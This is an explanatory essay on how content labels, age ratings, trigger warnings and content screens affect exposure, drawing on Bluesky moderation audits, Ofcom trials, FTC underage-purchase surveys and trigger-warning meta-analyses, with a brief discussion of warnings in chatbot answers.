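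Bluesky's own moderation service applies to everyone by default, which makes its accuracy more important. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, audited the service, which issued 18.3 million labels in 2025. They examined 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 84% were harmful. Among 1,000 random posts, they judged 4.5 times as many harmful as the service had labelled, a recall of only 22%. A reader who set every label to "hide" would still see nearly four fifths of what these researchers considered harmful. That estimate is rough, because a random sample probably contains few harmful posts and other judges might define harm differently.

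Labels are also less useful when they arrive late. Singh and colleagues found that the median delay was 7.1 seconds for the "porn" label and 8.4 days for "rude", which seems to need more human judgment. After eight days, most people who will ever read a rude reply have probably already read it, so their settings for that label had no effect.

### Do people use the settings?

A choice between "hide", "warn" and "ignore" helps only users who make it or who like the default. In a survey for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, just 26% of people said they had ever used content controls. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) describes two randomised trials that Ofcom and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, then ran on an imitation social network called WeConnect.

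In the first trial, 3,500 UK adults signed up to WeConnect and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then browsed 24 posts. Under the first setting, 12 of these contained hate, violence or misinformation, and under the second only two did. The researchers randomly varied the sign-up page, and later tested one more version on another 700 people. Each person who chose the reduced setting had ten fewer sensitive posts in the feed, so the average exposure under each design follows from the share who chose it:

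| Sign-up page | Chose reduced content | Average sensitive posts in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| "All content types" pre-selected | 15% | 10.5 |
| Nothing pre-selected | 24% | 9.6 |
| Nothing pre-selected, examples of sensitive content shown | 29% | 9.1 |
| "Reduced sensitive content" pre-selected (later test) | 42% | 7.8 |

Showing examples reduced average exposure by about 5%. Switching the pre-selected option from "all" to "reduced" lowered exposure by about a quarter, though that comparison is less reliable because the 700 people took part separately. Short tutorials about sensitive content had no significant effect on the choice, and 73% of those who could skip the tutorial did.

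*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the same trial. Only five people in the group with nothing pre-selected clicked "Learn more" to find out what "sensitive" meant. The researchers mainly tested whether people would keep their choice after browsing, and treated the figures for the initial choice as exploratory. 87% kept their setting both when "All content types" was pre-selected and when nothing was, although the researchers had expected more people to change their minds if a default had steered them.

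People might keep a setting because they don't much care or because neither option suits them, but the second trial provides some evidence that inertia matters too. All 3,602 participants started on "All content types", and without a prompt only 4% checked their settings. With the most effective prompt, 25% did. That prompt usually appeared just after someone had disliked a sensitive post, and it included the information that the change took two steps. No more than 13% finished on reduced content with any prompt, although 49% of participants said they were usually comfortable with reduced content and only 39% with all types. Curiosity may explain part of this gap, since 41% of those who didn't check their settings wanted to see what was on the platform. An unfamiliar imitation network probably makes people more curious than one they use every day.

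Finer choices seem to help. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) reports a trial with a nationally representative sample of more than 3,650 UK adults that varied the wording, layout and granularity of the settings. With granular choice, more than seven in ten participants used the controls to reduce sensitive content. Changing the wording had no effect, while visual cues led more people to choose safer settings but sometimes made the page seem less trustworthy. The seven-in-ten figure is the share in one group, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. It is also hard to compare with the 24% in the sign-up trial, because someone who filters only one kind of content may count as having reduced exposure, whereas the earlier participants had to accept or reject the whole package.

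The result still makes it less likely that most people don't care. After the first two trials, the Behavioural Insights Team had suggested that a binary control might be too blunt. Participants in Ofcom's study *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* also wanted more granular filters, and worried that platforms would be biased about what to filter. Many did not want to filter out hateful posts about their own communities, because they wanted to know what others were saying, and some might want to support the people targeted. A single threshold for "sensitive" content would hide those posts along with the rest.

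Pre-selected options also matter for children. In a trial that the Behavioural Insights Team ran for Ofcom, 69% of 13- to 17-year-olds kept "Don't recommend harmful content" when it was pre-selected, and 51% chose it when it was not (Ofcom, *Boosting Children's Safety Online*, 2025). Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) tested settings for location, contacts and messages on a total of 8,918 adults and children. Most people in every group kept the protective defaults, and neither extra information nor extra steps increased the share who did.

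The same paper describes an earlier trial in which 2,800 adults used an imitation video site. Significantly more people avoided harmful content when the site skipped flagged videos automatically than when it played them. People skipped in similar numbers when the videos played automatically, but many had watched some of the harmful material first. Making a tool easier to use can have a more limited effect. In Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025), a simpler "Hide Post" button led to more posts being hidden, but not to more people hiding posts.

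All these trials were short and used imitation platforms, where participants had no friends to keep up with and no personalised feed. Ofcom has more confidence in its ranking of the designs than in the exact percentages. The trials also provide little evidence about distress.

### What happens when someone copies the content

The three systems divide the work differently, and this affects how well their labels survive outside the place where someone applied them.

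| | Traffic Light Protocol | Bluesky | User-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grades the content | The sender | A labeller, or the author | The platform |
| Who decides the treatment | The sender | Usually the reader, starting from the labeller's default | The user, starting from the platform's default |
| Who enforces it | The recipient | The app | The platform |
| What happens to the label in a copy | It survives if the copier includes it | It stays with the original post | The filter works only on the platform |

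TLP labels are the most durable because they are part of the document. FIRST requires them in the header and footer of every page, and directly before the information in an email or chat message. A recipient who forwards the whole file forwards the label too, but one who pastes a single paragraph into a new message may leave it out. The risk is greater in speech, because CISA advises listeners to assume that information is TLP:CLEAR, the loosest tier, if the speaker gives no label. If a speaker forgets to say that something is TLP:RED, the strictest tier, listeners who follow this advice will treat it as TLP:CLEAR.

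Bluesky's *Labels and moderation* explains that labellers sign their labels and distribute them separately from posts. A label applies to a post's address, so a repost that points to that address should keep the label. A screenshot of the spider uploaded as a new post has a new address and no label, so Ben's setting won't hide it until a labeller finds and labels it. His setting also won't hide the photograph if a friend sends it through another messaging service, because a content threshold set on one platform doesn't apply on others.

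Copying causes even more trouble for chatbots, whose answers people may paste into emails, essays and group chats. Suppose a user asks about kratom and Xanax and sends part of the reply to friends. A notice that the company's software displayed beside the answer is not in the copied text. If the model wrote a warning into the answer, the friends see it only if the user copies that part, and he may copy just the lines with the doses. The guard model's grade isn't copied either, and the pasted text has no address that another app could use to look it up. An access rule also fails, because the company checked the user but not the friends.

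The friends in effect get an unlabelled release. If half of an answer's readers see it without the warning, and all readers face the same risk, a warning that prevents a quarter of the harm among those who see it prevents only an eighth overall. This weakens the case for labelling over blocking, which would also have stopped the copies. In the cost model with *H* = 10, *B* = 2 and *c* = 0.2, the highest probability of harm at which labelling is better than blocking falls from about 0.19 to 0.18, even though the friends are spared the effort of reading the warning.

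A company can make a warning harder to lose by putting it in the same sentence as the dangerous detail, though anyone can still edit it out. Leaving out the doses is more reliable, because a copy can't contain details that the chatbot never gave.

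## Film and game ratings: what changes when someone enforces the label

Some film and game ratings, unlike a warning in a chatbot's answer, are backed by a cashier who can refuse the sale. Between 2000 and 2012, the US government repeatedly sent teenagers to attempt purchases and measured how often cashiers refused.

### Five tiers and a board of parents

Hollywood's first system was close to a choice between releasing and blocking. From 1934, under a set of rules known as the Hays Code, a studio that released a film without a certificate of approval risked a $25,000 fine. MPAA's *G is for Golden* (2018), a history by the film studios' trade association, describes the disputes the code had caused by 1966. In one, over *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, the two sides argued about the word "screw" and settled on "hump the hostess". In 1968 the association replaced the code with four ratings,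 and there are now five.

| Rating | Whom the cinema admits | What parents are told |
|---|---|---|
| G | Everyone | Nothing in the film should offend parents of younger children |
| PG | Everyone | Look into the film before letting younger children go |
| PG-13 | Everyone | A sterner warning about children under 13 |
| R | Under-17s only with a parent or adult guardian | Find out more, and generally leave young children at home |
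| NC-17 | Nobody aged 17 or under | Most parents would consider it too adult for their children |

PG and PG-13 are advisory, so a ten-year-old can buy a ticket to either kind of film. Access restrictions begin at R, which admits children only with a parent or guardian, while NC-17 excludes them even if a parent comes along.

The association added PG-13 in 1984, after concluding from films such as *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* that the gap between PG and R was too large. The new rating warned parents more strongly than PG but still let children of any age in. In 1990, NC-17 replaced the old X rating because the pornography industry had taken up X for its own films. That year the board also began adding short content descriptions to its ratings.

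Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), each rater must be a parent with a child between five and 15 when joining, may serve for up to seven years, and may have no other tie to the entertainment industry. The raters watch the whole film, cast separate ballots, and then discuss it, led by a senior rater. The Motion Picture Association says a simple majority decides the rating. Each rater then fills in a second ballot listing the content that made the rating necessary, and these ballots supply the rating's description.

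Some boundaries follow nearly fixed rules. Any drug use means at least PG-13, and so does a single use of one of the harsher sexual swear words. A second use means R, unless two thirds of the raters think most parents would accept PG-13. For everything else, the raters try to predict what most American parents would think of the film. The rating is therefore a prediction of parents' opinions, whereas a guard model's severity level is a judgment about the content. A film could get an R because parents dislike its language, even if the language harmed no child.

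Rating descriptions also omit content too mild to earn the rating, so a film rated R for "sexual content" may also contain PG-13 violence. This could easily mislead a parent who minds violence more than sex.

Game rating systems use similar tiers but different graders. *Video game rating systems in the US and Europe* (Dogruel and Joeckel, 2013) compares three of them. In the US, publishers send the ESRB a completed questionnaire and footage of crucial scenes, which independent raters then grade. PEGI, the European system, also relies on a questionnaire. In Germany, a tester plays the game and records footage for a board, and a public official has to ratify the board's decision.

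The ESRB's M rating, for "Mature", means a game is suitable for people 17 and over. The next rating up, "Adults Only", is formally another middle tier, but it comes close to blocking because the major American stores have generally declined to sell games that carry it.

### Teenagers at the counter

For its surveys, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recruited 13- to 16-year-olds to try to buy age-rated or explicit products without a parent. According to the FTC, 85% of those who tried to buy an M-rated game in 2000 succeeded. The share fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003 and 42% in the winter of 2005–06, when the teenagers visited 406 shops in 43 states. The FTC (2008) later reported a share of 20%.

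Most of this change seems to have come from clerks asking teenagers their age, which they did in 15% of visits in 2000 and 50% by 2005–06. Refusals rose from 15% to 58% over the same period. In the 2005–06 round, national chains asked more often than local shops (55% against 35%) and sold the game less often (35% against 63%). The ESRB had also enlarged its labels in 2003, but a larger label doesn't ensure that a clerk checks it.

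Later rounds allow a comparison across products. The first two columns below come from the FTC's survey of winter 2010–11 and its figures for the previous round. The third comes from the FTC's 2013 report, for which the teenagers shopped between April and June 2012.

| Share of underage shoppers who could buy | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 28% | 33% | 24% |
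| R-rated DVDs | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Unrated DVDs of films rated R in cinemas | 58% | 47% | 30% |
| Music with a parental advisory | 72% | 64% | 47% |

The label on music warns of explicit content but doesn't name an age, so clerks have no limit to apply. That may explain some of the difference between music and games. It can't explain the difference between DVDs and games, because R-rated films have much the same age limit as M-rated games, and teenagers could buy them more than twice as often.

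Comparisons within a single chain are more convincing, since the company and most of its customers are the same. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who asked for an M-rated game, but only 49% of those who asked for an R-rated DVD. In 2008 Best Buy refused 80% of underage game buyers and only 38% of those who wanted an R-rated DVD. Cinema chains differed just as much in how they applied the R rating. In 2008 National Amusements sold tickets to 13% of its underage visitors and Kerasotes to 80%, though both figures are rough because they come from only 15 visits to each chain.

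Unrated DVDs are a weakness in the rating scheme. Studios sold different cuts of R-rated films without a rating, and the FTC noted that some contained material that might have earned an NC-17. A shop that checks only for ratings would let teenagers buy the strongest version. In 2012 Walmart sold unrated DVDs to 33% of the teenagers and R-rated ones to 22%, while Barnes & Noble sold unrated DVDs to 14% and R-rated ones to 48%.

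A voluntary rule that shops apply can evidently restrict sales more than a law they ignore. No law required American shops to refuse underage buyers. Dogruel and Joeckel report that all the state laws meant to enforce game ratings had been suspended by the time they wrote. In the Netherlands, selling such products to children below the stated age is illegal, but Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) report in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* that shops generally ignored the limits.

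### From refused sales to less exposure

A child who is refused a sale may still get the game. The FTC's shoppers made single attempts, but a real teenager can try another shop. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, five attempts would give him about a 50% chance of getting the game. He could also ask an older friend, borrow a copy or use a parent's account. The surveys covered discs and cinema tickets, so they give no refusal rate for streaming or downloads, where an account setting usually replaces the clerk.

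Germany made game ratings mandatory in 2003, but a 2007 study cited by Jöckel and Dogruel found that half of fourth graders had played games restricted to people aged 16 or older. The rule fell far short of blocking access, but we can't tell how much it achieved without knowing what these children would have played if there had been no restriction.

Parents also enforce ratings, and for PG and PG-13 films they are the only ones who do. Iowa State University's *Video game ratings work, if you use them* (2017) reports that parents who use game ratings can limit the time their children spend on violent games. These parents probably supervise their children in other ways too, so the ratings may be only part of the reason.

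Nobody enforces ratings on adults. In an Australian study, *Evidence that digital game players neglect age classification systems*, many players said they paid ratings very little attention once they had grown up. A smaller group still used them to identify violence or sexual scenes they wanted to avoid. For that group, the rating works as a content description and is useful even without enforcement.

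Some labels give a clerk nothing to enforce. Both the ESRB and PEGI require a notice on games that sell loot boxes, which are random items bought with money, but the notice has no effect on the age rating, so it can appear on a game rated suitable for three-year-olds. *Beneath the label* points out that the notice also omits where in the game the loot boxes are, which makes it hard for a parent to act on. The study also found that companies' compliance with the labelling rules was unsatisfactory.

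### Do ratings attract the people they are meant to keep out?

Enforcement achieves less if the label itself made the teenager want the game. Psychologists have two explanations for why it might. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom try to win it back, often by doing the forbidden thing. According to commodity theory, people value things more when they are hard to get. The opposite prediction, called the "tainted fruit" effect, is that the label puts people off.

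Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published the best-known experiments in 1996. According to Wren's summary in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, they gave college students short descriptions of violent television films and found that warnings increased interest, especially warnings from the US Surgeon General. Students who tended to resist being told what to do were particularly drawn to the labelled films.

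In 2003 Bushman and Joanne Cantor pooled the research on television, films, games and music. According to Gosselt and colleagues, the pair found that labels made products less attractive to children under eight, then increasingly attractive up to about age 22, and less so after that. The average effect was 0.21 among children and adolescents and 0.25 among males of all ages, but almost zero (0.003) among females. If these figures are in standard deviations, the usual unit, 0.25 would be a modest shift of about a third of a point on the 10-point scale that Gosselt and colleagues later used.

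Later experiments disagree, possibly because they used different materials. Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009) tested the same idea with games and Dutch children. Decock and Van Looy (2011), in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit*, had people choose between game covers, and Gosselt and colleagues used the covers of real products.

| Experiment | Participants | Materials | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
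| Bushman and Stack | 360 US college students | Paragraphs about 12 invented films, with the label in capitals between asterisks | Stated interest | Warnings raised it |
| Nije Bijvank and colleagues | 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 | Paragraphs about 12 invented games, with official symbols | Stated wish to play | Stricter age labels and violence labels raised it |
| Decock and Van Looy | 20 minors and 21 adults | Invented covers with official or invented symbols | Choice between two covers | Labels attracted minors but not adults |
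| Gosselt and colleagues | 657 Dutch pupils aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15 | Covers of real games and DVDs, with symbols at normal size | Rated attractiveness | No rise |

Nije Bijvank and colleagues found the effect even in seven- and eight-year-olds, according to Fox News' *Study kids drawn to restricted video games*, although the meta-analysis had put the turning point at about age eight. HealthDay reported that labels for violent content appealed especially to boys.

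Gosselt and colleagues suspected that such results came from pairing a thin description with a conspicuous label. Someone who has read only a short description of a game will give a large warning a lot of weight. On a real cover, the label is a small symbol alongside a picture, a title and a blurb. The one earlier experiment that used real covers, a 1992 study of music albums by Peter Christenson, found that advisory labels put 11- to 15-year-olds off the albums.

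Each pupil in their experiment saw ten covers, six of which carried the symbols being tested, and rated each on four questions. The age symbols made almost no difference. The average score was 6.00 without a symbol, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough for the product and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. Symbols for violence, sex and bad language lowered the score of the 9- to 11-year-olds from 6.45 to 6.12. Judging by the test statistics, that drop is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would make it as large as the attraction the meta-analysis found among males. The 13- to 15-year-olds showed no reliable change, and neither did the 270 pupils who scored highest on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking, the group in which the theory predicts the strongest attraction.

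The pupils may have overlooked the symbols, and Gosselt and colleagues suggest testing this with eye-tracking. The younger pupils' reaction makes this less likely, at least for the content symbols. A more serious limitation is that the products were unfamiliar and only moderately appealing. Children might react differently to a famous game that all their friends are playing.

Decock and Van Looy also used covers and did find that labels made them more attractive, but only slightly. Each version of a cover appeared in 20 pairs, and minors picked a labelled version in about 1.4 more pairs on average than an unlabelled one, a difference of seven percentage points. They picked a cover with dark, violent artwork in almost nine more pairs than one with soft, childish artwork, so the picture mattered about six times as much as the label. With only 20 minors, the exact ratio means little, but the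 result supports the view that a label has less influence when people can see more of the product.

All four experiments measured what people said they wanted or picked on a screen, and none recorded what they went on to watch or play. Stated interest can differ from behaviour. In *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, Bushman (1998) offered 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. Those who read a Surgeon General's warning about fat wanted to taste the full-fat kind about as much as those who saw no label, but they chose lower-fat cheese when they had to pick one to eat (an effect of 0.24 standard deviations). However, the students could choose a similar cheese, while a teenager who wants one particular game may not see another as a substitute.

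The FTC's figures can be used to estimate how much a forbidden-fruit effect would matter. Suppose, generously, that a label makes 20% more teenagers try to get a game, and that without a label every one of them would succeed. If nobody enforces the label, exposure rises by 20%. If shops sell to 13% of those who try, and the rest give up, exposure falls by 84%. If shops sell to 47%, the rate for music, it falls by 44%. If harm is proportional to exposure, the label effect is −0.2 without enforcement, 0.84 for games and 0.44 for music.

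These figures shrink quickly when teenagers can get the game from other sources. If shops sell to 13% of the teenagers who try to buy the game, the benefit disappears once about 81% of those refused get it elsewhere. A forbidden-fruit effect is therefore mainly a danger for labels that nobody enforces or that people can easily get around.

### Standards that move

People who compare old and new films often complain of "ratings creep", a gradual loosening in which content that once earned an R now gets a PG-13. The American system allows for this by design. Under its rules, a rating should reflect the "current values" of most American parents, and the board should not try to change those values. In Boxoffice Pro's *Celebrating 50 Years of Movie Ratings*, the ratings body describes using surveys and focus groups to keep up with parents' concerns. If parents become more relaxed about violence,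 the board should give the same fight scene a milder rating.

Standards can also become stricter. The board began to consider smoking in its ratings in 2007, so a film with a lot of smoking could get a higher rating than an identical film from 1990.

Ratings may also drift because people who watch violent films for a living become less sensitive to them than the parents they are supposed to represent. When a studio submits several cuts of one film, the rules let the chair space out the screenings to avoid "diminished sensitivity" in the short term. The seven-year limit on a rater's service should help with the long-term problem.

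To measure ratings creep, researchers need to apply one fixed scale to films from different years. Counting the films that got each rating isn't enough, because a rise in PG-13 films could mean that raters had relaxed, that studios had cut material to reach a larger audience, or that films had become too violent for PG. Even if violence within PG-13 had clearly increased, researchers would need surveys of parents from each period to tell whether raters had followed parents' standards or moved away from them.

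A fixed standard also has problems. The Hays Code changed little until 1956, and by then successful films were openly breaking it. *Some Like It Hot* (1959), which features cross-dressing, gambling and gangsters, got six Oscar nominations. With a moving standard, the risk is that parents will judge a new PG-13 film by what they remember PG-13 allowing 30 years ago.

### PG-13 on Instagram

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced new restrictions on Instagram's Teen Accounts, "guided by" the PG-13 rating, that would limit teenagers to such content by default. The Motion Picture Association (formerly the MPAA) objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. In the letter, the association told Meta to dissociate both Teen Accounts and its "AI tools" from the rating system (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter*).

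The association objected mainly to how Meta assigned the grade. Its own raters are parents who watch entire films, while Meta's restrictions seemed to "rely heavily on artificial intelligence or other automated technology measures". The letter called the claimed link to PG-13 false and misleading. Meta replied that it had never meant to suggest the association had rated anything on Instagram, and that it had chosen a standard parents already knew.

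The two positions reflect a difference of scale. The film board rated nearly 30,000 films in its first 50 years, about 600 a year, which a group of people could watch in full. No group could watch everything that teenagers might see on Instagram, let alone grade a chatbot's answers before they appear. A platform has to automate film standards to use them, and software can follow the rule about swear words far more easily than it can predict what most parents would think of a scene in context.

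Meta had also used the name PG-13 for a different kind of restriction. In cinemas, PG-13 is advice to parents and keeps nobody out, whereas on Instagram it meant a filter that withheld stronger content from teenagers by default, which is closer to an access rule. A parent who took the comparison literally could overestimate how carefully someone had checked the content and underestimate how much the setting restricted.

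The association also had a commercial interest in the name. PG-13 is a registered trademark, and its value depends on parents' trust. If parents found unsuitable posts under a PG-13 setting, some might blame the film board. The X rating had already become useless for films after another industry adopted it.

In December 2025 Meta changed its wording to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association reached an agreement on 31 March 2026, effective 15 April. The association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) gives the terms. Meta must substantially reduce its references to PG-13 and add a disclaimer that the association neither rates content on Instagram nor endorses the settings, and that Meta's moderation systems differ from a ratings board, so the experience "may not be exactly the same". Meta said it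 would keep its content policies and continue applying them to Teen Accounts by default, so the agreement should have made little difference to what teenagers saw.

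## Trigger warnings and content screens: avoidance and distress

A sensitivity warning leaves people to decide for themselves whether to see the material, whereas a cinema can enforce a film's rating by turning away a teenager. For example, a lecturer might mention that next week's novel describes a rape, or a social network might put "graphic content" over a photograph. The best-studied kind of sensitivity warning is the trigger warning, a notice that material may bring back a past trauma or other painful experience. Its supporters say that it lets people skip material they would rather not see, and that those who go on can prepare themselves and will find it less upsetting.

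Testing whether warnings prepare people for upsetting material takes a different experiment from testing whether warnings lead people to avoid it. To test preparation, researchers warn a random half of the participants, show everyone the same material, and compare how upset the two groups are afterwards. To test avoidance, they have to let people skip the material and compare how many do so with and without a warning. If everyone gets a warning, they learn how many people go ahead, but not how many would have done so without one.

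### Twelve reports on trigger warnings

Slate magazine called 2013 the year of the trigger warning, but the first empirical study did not appear until 2018, according to Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings*. The psychologists Bridgland, Jones and Bellet wrote that essay shortly after pooling the research in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023), which combined 12 reports with more than 7,000 participants from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand.

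The psychologists started with 407 records, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, a post on a mental health research blog. After removing duplicates, they screened 236 abstracts and read 20 papers in full. To qualify, a warning had to tell people that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected with their past. The psychologists left out general warnings such as PG-13, so their results don't apply to film ratings. They also left out studies that measured none of their four outcomes.

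The pooled effects below are in standard deviations. They come from the 2022 preprint, which Life in Mind summarises in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* gives the number of studies for each effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
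| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

There is strong evidence that warnings do not help people prepare for distressing material. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to warnings, they would reduce distress afterwards by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. Warnings also raise anxiety beforehand by an estimated 0.43 standard deviations, so the average person with a warning is more anxious than about two thirds of people without one, though the wide interval leaves the size of this effect uncertain.

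The warnings made people anxious, so people were evidently reading them. The authors suspect that people don't know what to do with the information, which would make a warning little use as preparation. In one study they describe, participants reported what came to mind when they saw a warning related to their most distressing experience, and most did not mention any helpful way of coping.

The result for avoidance is less precise. Suppose 15% of people would skip some material without a warning. If a positive effect means more avoidance, the usual conversion from standard deviations to odds implies that about 16% would skip it with a warning, with an interval from 13% to 21%. The change in the number of viewers would then be between a 2% rise and a 7% fall. If harm is proportional to viewing, even the 7% fall is smaller than the 12% effect the label needed to break even in the earlier invented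 example. But if half of people would skip the material without a warning, the top of the interval would cut viewing by nearly a fifth.

The pooled average also combines experiments with conflicting results. Bridgland and colleagues call the avoidance findings mixed because some experiments found no effect and others found that warnings increased engagement. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) mentions an experiment in which people choosing between articles were more likely to pick those with warnings, which would be a forbidden-fruit effect.

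Most of the experiments lasted a single session and measured reactions immediately, so they can't rule out small effects in either direction that build up over years of warnings.

### Who lifts the cover

Instagram covers some photographs with a content screen, which blurs the image and shows a short warning. Unlike a text warning, the screen keeps the image hidden until the user chooses to uncover it. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* reports two studies of whether people leave the screen in place. In the first, about 80% said they would uncover the image, and in the second, which used an imitation feed, about 85% uncovered it. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave the image covered.

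Testing people with only one covered image is weak evidence, because they might uncover it out of curiosity and then learn to leave later ones covered. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, therefore mixed covered images with pleasant and neutral ones. Most people uncovered the first covered image they saw, and about 53% uncovered all of them. Symptoms again made no difference.

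*A nervous wait* (2023) gives more detail on 263 Americans from the same project, who browsed for five minutes at their own pace. On average they came across 20 covered images and uncovered 71% of them, and 95% uncovered at least one. These figures exclude 34 people who said they had uncovered images because they thought the task required it.

The researchers concluded that the screens may be ineffective as a deterrent. That is fair if the aim is to stop most people from looking, but harder to justify if it is to reduce exposure. In an ordinary feed, people who scroll to an uncovered photograph will usually see it. If everyone would have seen these pictures without the screens, the screens prevented about 15% of exposure to the single image and 29% across the series. Either figure exceeds the 12% break-even in the invented example, provided that the people who left the screens on would have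 been harmed as much as the rest.

That proviso matters because people who find an image easy to resist may also be the ones it would have bothered least. Some would also have scrolled past an uncovered photograph too quickly to take it in, so the true reduction could be smaller. On the other hand, participants in an experiment have little else to look at, so users of a real feed may be less willing to stop and click.

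Any reduction in viewing probably comes from the blur rather than the warning text. Bridgland's doctoral thesis, *Is forewarned forearmed?*, reports that people seemed eager to view distressing material when it was marked with a trigger warning rather than a neutral message. If the blur is responsible for the reduction, a platform could remove the warning and keep the blur without exposing more people, although users would know less about what they were uncovering.

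### The anxiety a screen causes

*A nervous wait* also tests whether the screens are unpleasant. The 263 people who browsed at their own pace became more anxious, but they had seen disturbing photographs as well as screens, so the researchers could not tell which caused it. Those who uncovered everything became no more anxious than the others.

In a second experiment, 203 people viewed a fixed sequence of 60 items for five seconds each. Forty were pleasant or neutral pictures. The other 20 were Instagram-style screens for one group and plain grey squares for the other, and nobody could uncover anything. Anxiety rose by 0.39 standard deviations in the group shown the screens and did not change in the group shown the squares. Nearly half of the second group believed the squares hid something unpleasant, but those people did not become more anxious either. Suspicion alone therefore doesn't seem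 to be enough to raise anxiety. The screens had both a blur and a written warning, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

A third experiment tested whether screens help prepare people for disturbing photographs. All 220 participants saw the photographs, and half saw a screen for five seconds before each one. Anxiety rose sharply in both groups, by similar amounts. The data were about six times as likely if the screens had no effect on anxiety as if they had one. The paper calls this strong evidence, although a result of that size counts only as "substantial" on the scale it cites. The evidence on negative mood in general was weaker and suggested, if anything, that the screens made it slightly worse.

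Ethics rules make the results of such experiments harder to interpret. All participants had read that some images might be graphic before they agreed to take part, so even the unwarned group had received a kind of warning. People who come across a photograph of a corpse among holiday pictures have had no such notice, and a screen might help them more.

The two experiments suggest that people who leave the screens in place feel less anxiety than those who click through, even though the screens themselves cause some. Judging by the test statistics, the photographs raised anxiety by about 1.3 standard deviations, more than three times as much as the screens alone. For people who click through, the warning doesn't reduce the anxiety the photograph causes.

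### A week of warnings on real feeds

In 2025 Bridgland and two colleagues studied trigger warnings outside the laboratory. They asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a seven-day diary of the warnings they saw on social media and what they did next. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* reported that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning then viewed the content, mostly out of curiosity.

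That figure appears to count people, not warnings. Dolan (2025), in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, reports that nearly half of the participants saw at least one warning, and that those who did saw about four on average. Around 11% of this group consistently avoided the content and more than a third always looked, which leaves roughly half who looked at some of it and skipped the rest. If that half skipped one in four of the posts with warnings, and everyone in the group saw the same number, the group would have skipped nearly a quarter of them overall. The 11% is also perhaps only 14 people.

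Some of those who skipped the content were not interested in it. Others wanted to avoid particular subjects, such as cruelty to animals, and a few felt that the content would be overwhelming or did not suit their mood. At least some of these people were using warnings as their supporters intend, to choose what to see and when.

The diary can't show how much the warnings changed people's behavior, because it doesn't record what the same people would have done without them. Suppose participants viewed 80% of the posts that carried warnings. The warnings cut exposure by a fifth if participants would otherwise have viewed all of those posts, left it unchanged if they would have viewed 80% anyway, and increased it by a third if they would have viewed only 60%.

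Flinders University nonetheless suggests that warnings may lead people to engage with content they would otherwise ignore. Participants most often said they looked out of curiosity, which fits that idea, but people are also curious about posts without warnings. Participants may also have forgotten warnings they scrolled past, which would make the viewing rate look higher than it was.

To measure the effect on real feeds, a platform would have to remove the warning from a random share of the posts that qualify for one. Ofcom did something similar on an imitation video site, where it compared viewers who saw alerts before potentially harmful clips with a control group that saw none. Verian, a research company that worked on Ofcom's trials, concluded that alerts effectively encourage people to skip such clips. This conflicts with the pooled result for trigger warnings. The alerts may have worked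 better because they gave viewers the option to skip a clip just as they were deciding whether to watch it.

People skipped more in Ofcom's research than in the Instagram studies. The law firm Wiggin, in *The potential impact of autoplay and autoskip on online safety*, says that 51% of participants in an earlier Ofcom study chose to avoid the harmful material. But a high skipping rate, like a high viewing rate, has to be compared with the rate when there is no alert, since many people may not want to watch a violent clip either way.

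### Do the right people avoid it?

A warning that nine in ten people ignore could still be worthwhile if the tenth needs it. A car crash survivor might be glad to skip one video a month, but that benefit would barely show in an average over everyone who came across the video.

The Instagram and diary studies count against this, since people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, depression or anxiety were no more likely to avoid content. But those measures are fairly crude, because a general symptom score can't show whether the material matched the person's own trauma. The crash survivor may have no reason to avoid content with a warning about surgery.

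Kimble, Flack and colleagues (2021), in *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, assigned 319 American undergraduates a passage from Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye* that describes physical and sexual assault. In a note, they offered each student another passage of the same length without such content. Only 14 took the offer, so 95.6% read the assault passage. Among students who had been assaulted, 126 of 130 read it, as did 41 of the 42 whose symptoms suggested post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The most common reason for switching was that the other passage seemed more interesting.

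This shows that most students with a relevant trauma will read such a passage when asked to, but not that they would choose to read it on their own. They were earning course credit in a room with a researcher, and Kimble and colleagues suggest that some may have read it simply because it was assigned. All of them knew about the content from the consent form, so the experiment has no unwarned group.

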